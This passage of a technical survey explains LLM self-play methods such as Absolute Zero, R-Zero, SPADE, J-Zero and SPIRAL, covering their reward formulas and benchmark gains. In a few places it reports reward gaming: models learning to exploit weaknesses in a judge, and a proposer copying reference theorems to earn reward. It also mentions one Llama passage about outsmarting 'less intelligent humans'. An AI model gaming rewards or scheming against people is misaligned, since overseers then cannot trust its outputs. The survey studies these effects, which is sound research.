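In eva, the solver writes several answers to each prompt, and a fixed reward model scores them. The creator then picks prompts with probability proportional to the difference between their best and worst scores. A prompt with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 has a difference of 0.7, so the creator is seven times as likely to pick it as one with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, which has a difference of 0.1. The creator writes variations on the chosen prompts, and the solver trains on its best and worst answers to them. Like GRPO, eva gains little from prompts whose answers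 all score the same.

Ye and colleagues tested eva on Google's Gemma 2 9B using Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions. One round of DPO raised the win rate from 41.3% to 51.6%. A second round with eva's prompts raised it to 60.1%, about the same as a round with new, mostly human-written prompts (59.8%). Choosing prompts at random and rewriting them gave 57.5%, so new prompts accounted for more of the gain than the selection rule did. Favouring prompts with the smallest differences gave only 52.3%.

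The proposers in later methods learn from a reward of their own, but eva's creator does not. It can check answers only with the reward model, which may be unreliable on prompts unlike those it was trained on. Ye and colleagues found that eva worked better with better reward models.

### The state of the method in 2026

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, reviewed self-play research and found that most of it concerns tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and programming. Much less of it concerns open-ended tasks, for which SPIN and its successors were largely designed.

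One reason is that judges are still easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could distract from quality. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. Without explicit criteria, the models' average accuracy ranged from about 37% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o mini to 54% for GPT-5.1. With a list of criteria, it ranged from 64% to 84%. These figures understate how well the models judge ordinary answers, because the comparisons target known weaknesses, but a model in training can learn to exploit the same weaknesses.

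Yu and colleagues also show that gains can fade quickly in a related method, where a model trains on its own most common answers. Two mathematics models improved for three rounds, from 37.1 to 40.3 and from 45.3 to 50.6, but further rounds helped little or made them worse. Yu and colleagues did not rerun SPIN, so this is a similar pattern in a different method rather than a second replication.

### Could this kind of training produce stages?

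SPIN gives little reason to expect the strategic dependence seen in hide-and-seek, because every feature of a target answer is worth copying from the first round. The opponent's progress only changes which differences from the target answers remain. Obvious differences may disappear before subtle ones, and some skills may build on others, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers could produce the same order.

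Even the clearest change in behaviour may not last. When prompted about economic growth in Horsham, another English town, the model gave no growth figures after one or two rounds of SPIN. After three, its answer included a disclaimer about lacking recent data, but also a growth forecast of 2.3%. This is only one example, but a stage in the model's learning should be more stable.

When a judge compares answers, an answer's chance of winning depends on the opponent. But if the judge in effect gives each answer a single score, and the higher score is more likely to win, the highest-scoring answer is the best choice against every opponent. As the opponent improves, the win rates change but their order does not. The best choice can depend on the opponent only if the judge's preferences cannot be reduced to such a ranking, and the model may then cycle between answers instead of improving.

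Of these methods, eva has the best chance of producing stages, because new prompts can require new skills. Its prompts shifted towards mathematics and programming, and their average complexity, which Gemini 1.5 rated on a five-point scale, rose from 2.90 to 3.84 in the first round and to 3.98 by the third. But Ye and colleagues measured scores rather than qualitatively new behaviours. The order of the prompts also made almost no difference: a model trained on the original and new prompts together scored 59.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 60.1% for the model that learned the original prompts first.

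## How does a model train on problems it sets itself?

In a proposer-solver loop, a language model writes problems in one role and tries to solve them in another. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns the most for problems that the solver solves only some of the time.

Unlike the tasks that Alice set for Bob, these problems do not come with a guaranteed answer. Of the two best-known systems, Absolute Zero finds the answer by running code, and R-Zero uses the most common answer among the solver's attempts.

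### One round of the loop

Most of these systems repeat the same six steps, although the order varies a little:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems. Its prompt may include a few earlier problems and ask for something different.
2. A filter discards unusable proposals, such as programs that crash.
3. The solver makes several rollouts at each remaining problem.
4. A verifier, a vote or a judge decides which rollouts are correct.
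5. The solver earns a reward for each correct rollout, and the proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates both roles, and the next round begins with new problems.

Some systems use one model for both roles and switch between them with a prompt. Others train two copies of the base model separately.

### Absolute Zero: problems about code

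Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model and three kinds of problem. Each involves a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver sees part of this and has to work out the rest:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and finds an input that produces it.
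- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output, so the model can set a problem without knowing the answer. For induction, the proposer takes a program from an earlier problem and writes new inputs and a description. The solver sees only half the examples, and its program must also work on the other half, so a list of special cases will not pass.

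Before a problem enters training, its program must run without errors, return a value, and avoid a list of packages that could damage the system. It must also give the same output on two runs, which excludes most programs that behave randomly, though one that returns a coin flip would still pass half the time.

In one problem the model wrote, the program takes a list of numbers and a target, calculates the running totals, and looks for two totals that differ by the target. It returns the earlier of the two. The solver had to find an input that makes the program return 1. It first considered the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more tries it considered 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, and the earlier of them is 1. The proposer had written a different input, but this one counted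 as correct because it gives the right output.

Training began with one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. The base model used it as an example to write a starting collection of problems. As the collection grew, the model used problems from it as examples for writing new ones. Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without this program. "Zero data" means only that people supplied no problems or answers for this phase of training.

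If s is the solver's solve rate on a problem, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s is 0 or 1.

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for breaking the format. A proposal that fails the filter also receives −1.

When updating the model, Absolute Zero compares each rollout's reward with the average for all rollouts in the same role and on the same kind of problem, whereas GRPO compares it only with other rollouts on the same problem. Absolute Zero therefore keeps six separate averages. A problem that the solver always gets right can still change the model, because its rewards are above the average for other problems of that kind.

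### R-Zero: problems in mathematics

Running code cannot check the answers to most mathematics questions written in ordinary language. So in *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the solver answer each question ten times and treated its most common answer, called a pseudo-label, as correct.

R-Zero trains two copies of the same base model. The proposer's prompt asks for a new competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. Let p̂ be the share of the solver's attempts that give the most common answer. The proposer's reward is

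r = max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − c),

where c is a penalty for repetition. To calculate it, a program groups questions with similar wording and sets c to the group's share of the batch. If an eighth of the questions are near-copies of one another, each of them loses 0.125. A question in the wrong format earns nothing.

The two models take turns training. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed, then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps the questions on which between three and seven of the ten attempts agree. The solver then trains on them for 15 steps, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other. The main experiments ran this cycle three times.

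Huang and colleagues also tried using one model for both roles, as in Absolute Zero. Its average mathematics score peaked at 47.31 after the first round, while two separate models reached 49.12 after three rounds. Its pseudo-labels were also less accurate from the start (63% compared with 71%). Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero is less exposed to this problem because Python supplies its answers.

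### What each reward favours

The two formulas look similar but favour different problems. The table applies them to eight attempts, leaving out R-Zero's repetition penalty.

| Number of attempts out of 8 | Absolute Zero's reward, if this many are correct | R-Zero's reward, if this many give the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot happen |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
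| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero rewards the proposer most when the solver succeeds only once, and gives it nothing when the solver never succeeds. A proposer that aims for a single success will often get none. For a problem whose true solve rate is p, the expected reward over eight attempts is (1−p) − (1−p)⁸. The first term is the average of 1 − s, where s is the observed success rate, and the second removes the reward of 1 that eight failures would otherwise earn. The expected reward is highest at a solve rate of about 26%. With 16 attempts, the best solve rate falls to about 17%, because a hard problem is less likely to go unsolved.

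R-Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when half of the attempts agree. An attempt counts as a success if it gives the most common answer, so there is always at least one success. If all eight answers are different, the success rate p̂ is one eighth and the proposer still earns 0.25, even though the question may make no sense.

R-Zero measures how often the solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and the solver's eight attempts give 15 four times, 12 twice, and 9 and 20 once each. A verifier with the right answer would give a solve rate of 25%, and training would make 12 more likely. Because half the attempts agree on 15, R-Zero instead gives the proposer the full reward of 1, keeps the question, and trains the solver to answer 15. If all eight attempts give 15, the proposer's reward is zero in both R-Zero and Absolute Zero, but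 Absolute Zero treats the problem as too hard because every answer is wrong, while R-Zero treats it as too easy because every answer agrees.

Huang and colleagues justify the peak at one half with the formula from Bae and colleagues. An even split does give a strong signal, but because the solver's reward also depends on agreement, the signal can reinforce a wrong answer.

The accuracy of the pseudo-labels depends on how good the solver already is. When Huang and colleagues checked samples of questions with GPT-4o, 79% of the pseudo-labels were right in the first round, and fewer were right in later rounds. The filter helps because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or has no answer. Without it, the average score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 in mathematics and from 31.15 to 26.69 in general reasoning. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics score further,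 to 45.76.

### Other ways to set and check problems

Later systems keep the loop but change where the problems come from or what checks the answers. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) gives the proposer only a topic, such as arithmetic, and trains both roles with reinforcement learning.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) treats the loop as a minimax game. The solver tries to maximize the reward for its answer to a request, and the proposer tries to minimize that reward. One model plays both roles, with an extra prompt when it is the proposer. The reward can come from a verifier or from a model of people's preferences, so the method also works for open-ended requests. But a proposer that gains only from low scores does best by writing impossible or meaningless requests, so the method adds a score for the quality of the exchange to both roles' rewards. Absolute Zero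 has less need for a quality score because its proposer earns nothing for a problem that the solver never solves.

When the same model plays both roles, the proposer has no information that the solver lacks. *SPICE* (2025) changes this by giving the proposer a document from a large collection. The proposer writes a question based on the document, and the solver has to answer without access to it. The document provides new subject matter and a reference for checking the answer. Yu and colleagues use lighter guidance: the proposer is given zero to five existing examples before it writes a question.

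*Explorer-Zero* (2026) is closer to the original Alice. Its proposer first acts in a software environment, and the system derives the task and its expected result from those actions, so each task is known to be possible. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, a model with 30 billion parameters scored 59.67 after this training and 62.65 after reinforcement learning on human-annotated tasks.

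#### SPADE: writing whole environments

A question with one final answer is poor practice for an agent that must act, see what happens and act again. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had the proposer write small interactive programs that set up a situation, respond to the solver's actions and set the reward. A simple example is a word-guessing game with six tries and feedback on each letter.

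The proposer also writes a hint, which may describe the key idea but not the answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 without it, and the difference between the two average scores measures how much there is to learn. The hint raised the average from 0 to 1 in one task and from 0.30 to 0.65 in another. If the solver succeeds either way, it has already mastered the task, and if it fails either way, the task is probably impossible or far too hard. Solve rate alone cannot distinguish an impossible task from a hard one that the solver could complete with a small insight.

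This difference makes up only 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depends on difficulty, and the proposer receives all of it when the success rate is between 40% and 60%. The proposer also draws on documents about mathematics and science, and on a record of earlier environments where the hint helped most.

The environments changed during training even though the proposer's instructions did not. Among 473 physics environments, the share whose opening text revealed the governing formula fell from 25% to 5%. The solver's approach seems to have changed too. In examples from one run, it at first worked out an entire answer in advance. By step 200 it was testing short guesses, and by step 300 it gathered evidence before committing to an answer. These are selected transcripts, so they do not show how sudden or general the change was.

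#### J-Zero: training the judge as well

Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no answer that a program can check. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a third model, a judge, to score each answer between 0 and 1. The solver is trained to raise its score. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, with a penalty for repetition. The solver then trains on the tasks where its scores vary most, much as eva chose which prompts to develop.

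To get past the limit set by a fixed judge, Chu and colleagues also trained the judge after each round, using two kinds of comparison that don't rely on its own scores. For the first, they assumed that the solver's answer to a task is better than the proposer's, because only the solver has trained to answer. For the second, they had the models break a task into parts, answer each part and combine the results, and assumed that the combined answer is better than one written in a single attempt.

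These assumptions are not always right. Chu and colleagues asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answer in each pair was better, leaving out ties. It preferred the solver's answer over the proposer's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later. It preferred the combined answer only 21% of the time in the first round, so most of those early labels trained the judge to prefer the worse answer. That figure rose above half from the fourth round on and later reached 70–80%. The two kinds of comparison complement each other because the first is more reliable early in training and the second is more reliable later.

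Despite its name, J-Zero relies on outside data. Its judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, already trained on a large collection of preferences.

### How much the models improve

The table gives average benchmark scores before and after training. The final column shows the control that best tests what is new in each method.

| System | Base model | Benchmarks | Before | After | Control |
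|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 3 coding, 6 mathematics | 39.8 | 46.8 | 45.4 when only the solver trains |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 3 coding, 6 mathematics | 40.2 | 50.4 | not run |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 7 mathematics | 42.57 | 49.93 | 45.01 with an untrained proposer |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | 7 mathematics | 48.64 | 53.72 | 52.10 with an untrained proposer |
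| SPADE | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 8 reasoning and coding | 50.2 | 58.3 | 53.0 with 400 hand-made environments |
| J-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 11 with checkable answers | 44.91 | 54.38 | 52.72 with a fixed judge |
| J-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 3 open-ended | 9.58 | 20.81 | 16.37 with a fixed judge |

All the systems improve on their starting models, but the controls show that a proposer can be useful without learning to set better problems. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver produced 5.6 of the 7 points gained. Zhao and colleagues conclude that training the proposer helps but may not be the most critical part. Variety mattered more, since the score fell to 43.8 without earlier problems as examples and to 43.3 with only deduction problems.

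In R-Zero, an untrained proposer accounts for about a third of the gain in the smaller model and two thirds in the larger one. These shares are approximate because the reported scores are inconsistent. On the project page, the larger model's score rises from 49.18 to 54.69, but only to 51.87 with an untrained proposer, which would put the untrained proposer's share at about half.

SPADE provides the strongest case for a proposer that adapts. A fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, raised the average score only to 53.0. When Liu and colleagues stopped training the proposer and removed its record of earlier environments, the average fell to 40.5, almost ten points below the starting model. Because they made both changes at once, this result does not show how much each contributes. Removing only the record gave 53.2, and removing only the documents gave 53.5.

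With a fixed judge, J-Zero achieves about 80% of the gain it gets with a trained judge on checkable tasks, and about 60% on open-ended ones. Training the judge mattered more over time, since the two versions were close for three rounds before the fixed-judge version levelled off. SPADE and J-Zero both report scores from the checkpoint that did best on the benchmarks, so their scores are probably slightly too high.

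In Absolute Zero, training on self-generated problems worked nearly as well as training on human-written ones when models started from the same base model. Starting from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero scored 46.8, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier model of that size, which had trained on 57,000 human-written examples. Another model, trained on 8,500 human-written problems, scored 46.3. Absolute Zero's best-known result, a score of 50.4 that beat models trained on human-written problems, came from starting with a 7-billion-parameter coding model instead.

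Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B, which started much lower, gained only 3.2. The Llama model also produced an isolated passage of reasoning about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The passage is not evidence of a lasting goal, but Zhao and colleagues take it as a reason to supervise such training.

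Self-play can also prepare a model to learn from human data. Huang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3 model on labelled mathematics problems, and it reached an average score of 53.15. When they ran R-Zero before training it on the same problems, it reached 56.84.

### Better reasoning or better test answers?

A base model often fails a test because of habits that have little to do with reasoning, such as writing on after the answer or putting the answer where the scoring program does not check. Reinforcement learning corrects these habits quickly, because an answer in the wrong format gets no reward. The main experiments in these papers do not include a run that rewards only the format, so it is unclear exactly how much of each gain comes from this correction, but several comparisons give a rough idea.

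*R-Zero* reports two different gains for Qwen3-4B-Base on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. On the project page, training raises the model's score from 37.38 to 51.53, a gain of 14 points. In the later version of the paper, training raises it from 50.58 to 55.47, a gain of 5. The untrained model is the same in both cases, so the 13-point difference between its two scores must come from how the test was run or scored. Most of the gain first reported therefore probably had nothing to do with better reasoning.

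Chu and colleagues found something similar when they tested R-Zero against their own method. On the same seven mathematics benchmarks, R-Zero raised the model's score from 44.31 to 48.36, a gain of about 4 points, compared with the 7.4 that Huang and colleagues reported.

On the benchmarks in *Absolute Zero*, the self-play model averages 46.8, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer trained from the same base model to follow instructions, averages 46.7. Self-play matched conventional post-training without using its data, but did not clearly go beyond what that training already elicits from the model.

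Zhao and colleagues consider the transfer from code to mathematics better evidence of reasoning. Their coding model trained only on problems about programs, yet gained 15.2 points in mathematics, compared with an average of 0.65 points for six models trained on human-written coding problems. However, four of the six started from the instruction-tuned version, which was already good at mathematics. The two that started from the same coding model as Absolute Zero gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Absolute Zero still gained much more, but part of its advantage may come from practice at reasoning towards a short final answer, which models get less of when they learn to write programs.

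SPADE started from instruction-tuned models in two of its three sizes, including the largest. These models had less to learn about formatting, so their gains are less likely to come from it. The largest model gained most on four sets of generated puzzles, which resemble its training environments, improving by 6 to 18 points. It gained 5.4 points on graduate-level science questions and only about 1 point on two sets of problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition.

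### Rewarding the proposer for what the solver learns

Solve rate is only a proxy for how much training on a problem improves the model. Zhao and colleagues define the proposer's reward in general terms as this expected improvement, but then use difficulty because it is easy to measure. Two problems with the same solve rate can exercise quite different skills, and one may be far more useful than the other.

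The direct way to tell whether new problems help the solver is to train a copy of it on some of them and test whether the copy improved, as a system called SOAR does. This takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead estimates the improvement without extra training.

The estimate uses gradients. A gradient lists how the model's error on a problem would change if each parameter increased slightly, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If two problems have gradients that point in similar directions, a small step that reduces the error on one also reduces it on the other. Let g be the gradient for a new problem with a verified solution, and g_ref the average gradient for a set of reference problems that represent the skills the researchers want. A step of size η on the new problem reduces the error on the reference problems by approximately

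η (g · g_ref),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, or (g · g_ref) / (|g| |g_ref|). It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

Dividing by the gradients' lengths prevents a problem from scoring highly just because its gradient is large. Imagine a model with two parameters and a reference gradient of (1, 0). Problem A has a gradient of (0.8, 0.6) and problem B has one of (2, 4). The dot products with the reference are 0.8 for A and 2 for B, so B ranks higher. The cosines are 0.8 and about 0.45, so A ranks higher, because most of B's effect is on something other than the reference skill. In a single run of each version, the average coding score was 58.31% with the cosine and 55.99% with the plain dot product.

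The main test used Absolute Zero's three kinds of coding problem and changed only the proposer's reward. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which neither the proposer nor the solver saw as text. As in Absolute Zero, the proposer earned a positive reward for a problem only if the solver sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Coding (3 benchmarks) | Mathematics (5 benchmarks) |
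|---|---|---|
| None | 46.63 | 40.54 |
| Solver only | 55.01 | 48.03 |
| Both roles, with Absolute Zero's reward | 56.91 | 47.72 |
| Both roles, with CompassPlay's reward | 58.41 | 50.37 |

Training only the solver again accounts for most of the improvement. Absolute Zero's reward added about 2 points in coding and nothing in mathematics. CompassPlay's reward added 3.4 points in coding and 2.3 in mathematics, which suggests that a proposer can learn to choose coding problems that also help with mathematics. The evidence is stronger for coding, where the three CompassPlay runs had very similar scores. In mathematics their scores varied by nearly 3 points, about as much as the gain over Absolute Zero's reward, and the solver-only version was run just once. CompassPlay also had solutions to its 32 reference problems, which the other versions lacked.

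A proposer rewarded for matching a reference gradient can also earn that reward by copying. In a version for theorem proving, the proposer saw the theorem whose proof supplied the reference gradient. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible proposals were near-copies of the theorem they were supposed to build on, many with only the names changed. A copy's gradient points in almost the same direction as the reference, but the solver learns little new from it. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original reduced the copying.

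## What do models learn from playing language games against themselves?

In a language game, a model plays against a copy of itself in text and learns from the result. It improves most clearly at following the rules, keeping track of the game and reasoning before each move. Some of this improvement carries over to mathematics and science tests, but ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems improves the same base model at least as much.

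### How a game becomes training data

A program runs the game and, on each turn, gives the model a prompt with the rules, its role and everything that player is allowed to see. The model writes its reasoning and then a move. The program checks that the move is legal, updates the game and prompts the same model again in the other role. In a card game, each prompt shows only one hand, so each player's cards stay hidden from the other even though both players share the same parameters.

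When the game ends, the winner typically gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. In the simplest version, training makes everything the winner wrote more probable, including its mistakes, and everything the loser wrote less probable, including its good moves. These errors average out only over many games.

The game's rules determine who wins, so the method does not need the pseudo-labels that R-Zero gets by voting. People still have to choose or design the game.

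### Adversarial Taboo

*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes SPAG, a method that uses a word game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but may not say it. The defender wins by announcing the word correctly and loses by guessing wrong. The game is a draw if neither has won after five turns.

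Suppose the word is "bridge". The attacker asks how people in an old town reach the market across the river. A defender who replies that they walk over the bridge loses, but a more careful one says they go on foot. The attacker then asks what happens when a tall ship needs to pass, and the defender guesses the word and wins. Each hint that makes the defender more likely to say the word also makes the word easier to guess.

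Training has four steps:

1. GPT-4 plays against itself on about 30,000 words, and the model learns to imitate the winners. Without this step, the open models did not reliably follow the rules.
2. The model plays against a copy of itself, using words from a list of the 50,000 most common.
3. It trains on the attacker's turns from games the attacker won and the defender's turns from games the defender won. Cheng and colleagues left out the losers' turns because learning from them could make training unstable and damage the model's general language ability.
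4. The new model plays another round, for three rounds in all.

During self-play, the model also trains on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general instructions with answers. The table shows the geometric mean of eight benchmarks, most of them tests of reasoning.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| Imitation of GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then Alpaca only | 51.20 | 55.80 |
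| Imitation, then one round of self-play | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Two rounds | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Three rounds | 52.58 | 56.75 |

The first round raised the Llama model's score by 1.47 points, but training on Alpaca alone raised it by 0.98, so the game added about half a point. The game probably contributed more to the gains in later rounds, because when Cheng and colleagues trained the original Llama model on Alpaca three times, its score peaked after the second pass and then fell.

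Cheng and colleagues also tried two guessing games with no adversary, 20 Questions and Guess My City. After training on them, the Llama model scored 47.79 and 48.78 respectively, both below its untrained score. The subject matter may be as much a cause as the lack of competition, because they suspect that Guess My City covers too narrow a range of topics.

The models got better at Taboo. They won more often against GPT-4 after each round, and defenders became harder to trick. Cheng and colleagues did not study whether the models had learned to bluff or cheat in other settings, and they recommend safety checks on models trained this way.

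### Cooperation and competition

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) tested whether self-play needs a competitive game. It used Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can score at most 10 points. The players exchange messages and then submit proposals. If the proposals are incompatible, both players score zero.

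Each player's reward is X + λY, where X is the value of the player's own items, Y is the value of the other player's items, and λ sets how much the other player's items count. Suppose there are two books, a hat and three balls. The first player values each book at 1, the hat at 2 and each ball at 2. The second values them at 3, 4 and 0. If the first player takes the balls and the second takes the rest, their items are worth 6 and 10.

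| Objective | λ | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Semi-competitive | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Strictly competitive | −1 | −4 | 4 |

In the strictly competitive version, the first player would do better to refuse the deal and get zero. In every unequal split, one player would do better to refuse, so two perfectly rational players have nothing to gain from negotiating.

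Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself per round, fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. In the semi-competitive game, the model's average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 against itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. In the cooperative game, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with itself and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people. GPT-4 without this training, also playing with itself, scored 4.3 in the semi-competitive game and 8.8 in the cooperative one.

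Most of the improvement came from reaching deals more often. At first, GPT-3.5 reached a deal with itself in 6.8% of games, partly because it invented items or contradicted its own offers. After training, it did so in more than 90%. Its scores in semi-competitive games with people rose over the rounds, but showed no upward trend among games that ended in a deal. Even after training, only 49% of all its semi-competitive games with people ended in a split that could not be improved for one player without making the other worse off. The model had learned to follow the rules and make consistent offers, but showed little sign of bargaining better.

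The model improved only minimally in the strictly competitive version. It got better at reaching agreements with itself, but not at playing GPT-4, and it routinely failed to reach agreements with people. Liao and colleagues offer several reasons. In theory, communication is useless between rational players with opposite interests. There were also too few games with a positive score to learn from, so they had to add games that ended in a deal worth zero. The model then overfitted to its own way of playing.

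These reasons apply more to this game and this training method than to competition in general. In Taboo, an attacker who wants to win can't safely refuse to engage, and later work successfully trained models on a competitive negotiation game by having them learn from losses as well as wins.

### SPIRAL: three games and a baseline for each role

That later work is *SPIRAL*, in which Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three zero-sum games:

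- Tic-tac-toe, in which both players can see everything.
- Kuhn Poker, a tiny form of poker with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player gets one card and can bet, call or fold.
- Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources that they value differently, and each tries to end up with the more valuable collection.

In Kuhn Poker, the right move can depend on the opponent. A player facing a bet loses one chip by folding, and wins or loses two by calling. A player with the jack should always fold, because the jack cannot win. A player with the queen wins only if the opponent is bluffing with the jack. If the chance of a bluff is q, calling gains 2q − 2(1−q) chips on average, or 4q − 2, which is better than −1 when q is above one quarter. Calling with a queen is therefore worth learning only against an opponent who bluffs often enough, just as locking ramps in hide-and-seek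 is worth learning only against seekers who climb them.

One model plays both roles, but the roles are not equally easy. In tic-tac-toe, the first player earns more reward on average even when both sides play equally well. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average of reward, or baseline, for each role in each game. After a game with reward R, the baseline b becomes 0.95b + 0.05R, and the advantage is R − b.

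If the first player's average reward is 0.3 and the second player's is −0.3, a win with a reward of 1 has an advantage of 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, for whom winning is harder. A single average for both roles would be useless because each game's two rewards add up to zero, so the average would always be zero.

Without separate baselines, the updates became erratic and the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, which Liu and colleagues call "thinking collapse". Its math accuracy fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150 of 400, and after step 200 the updates shrank to almost nothing. The game rewards only the result, so nothing directly reinforces written reasoning, and the model can lose it if the updates are too noisy to reflect its benefit.

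### Self-play against fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained the model against opponents that did not learn. The table compares these runs with self-play on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| Kuhn Poker against Mistral Small 3 | 32.8 |
| Kuhn Poker against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 37.6 |
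| Imitation of 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B | 38.4 |
| Self-play, negotiation | 40.0 |
| Self-play, tic-tac-toe | 41.3 |
| Self-play, Kuhn Poker | 41.4 |
| Self-play, all three games | 42.3 |

A fourth kind of opponent, which chose legal moves at random, caused training to collapse. It was easy to beat in principle, but it never broke the rules, so the model could win only by making a valid move on every turn. If each move is valid 60% of the time, five in a row are valid less than 8% of the time. Mistral and Gemini sometimes made invalid moves, which gave the model some early wins. In self-play, the opponent makes invalid moves about as often as the model does.

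The model won none of its games against Gemini at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. Liu and colleagues think that it eventually learned to exploit Gemini's fixed patterns of play, which helped little elsewhere. In self-play, the model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against the version from 16 steps earlier. They take this as evidence that the opponent stayed about as strong as the model. It did, but a model that cycled between strategies without improving would produce similar win rates, so the benchmark scores are better evidence of progress.

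Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, also compared opponents of different strengths and found that self-play worked best. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct on six games against random players, copies of itself and a search program at six levels of skill. Self-play produced the most varied moves and the most even mix of good and bad ones. Duplicating data from games against the weakest search program to match the self-play data in amount or mix made the trained model worse. They measured only success in games, so their results do not show whether the skills transfer to mathematics.

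### From poker to mathematics

To find out what carried over, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring patterns in the model's reasoning. It identified three, then searched for them in 290 games of Kuhn Poker and 46,792 solutions to math problems, taken from the start of training, step 128 and the end (step 400).

The first pattern, expected value calculation, such as weighing a call against a fold, rose from 15% to 78% in poker and from 12% to 28% in mathematics. The second, case-by-case analysis, reached 72% in poker and 71% in mathematics. The third is pattern recognition, such as noticing that the sum of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by three. It reached 35% in poker and 45% in mathematics. Over the same period, the model's average mathematics score rose from 31.2 to 39.6.

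One problem, about rounding the ages of events in the early universe to the nearest power of ten, shows this change in progress. The model seems to have learned to lay out its reasoning carefully before its answers became accurate. At step 16, it answered all three parts in one block of text and got the last one wrong. At step 128, it divided the problem into three labelled cases but still rounded incorrectly. At step 400, it kept the cases and correctly rounded 13.8 billion years to 10 billion. Liu and colleagues count the whole solution as correct, although its other two answers, 20 minutes and 400,000 years, are not powers of ten.

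They describe the similar rates of case-by-case analysis, 72% in poker and 71% in mathematics, as near-perfect transfer. But the rates could also be similar if the model already divided mathematics problems into cases that often before training. The rise in expected value calculation from 12% to 28% is better evidence, because it compares the same kind of problem before and after training. Even this rise does not show that the pattern caused the higher scores, since any training that encourages longer, more orderly answers might increase all three patterns.

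The results for individual games also fit poorly with an explanation based on poker skills. Tic-tac-toe involves no chance and no hidden cards, yet training on it raised the benchmark average almost exactly as much as training on poker did. The three specialist models differed mainly in how well they played other games. In contests among them, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its games of Pig Dice, a dice game about when to stop, and the tic-tac-toe specialist won 56.0% of its games of Snake. The improvement in mathematics may therefore come from something more general that all three training games encourage, such as working through a problem before answering.

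### Rewarding reasoning that should transfer

In SPIRAL, a win counts the same whether the model calculated the odds or relied on a rule of thumb about kings and queens. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, changed the reward to favour reasoning that looks useful outside the game. They kept the same three games and the same base model, and used GPT-4 to score the reasoning. The new advantage is

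A′ = A × φ + 0.2ψ,

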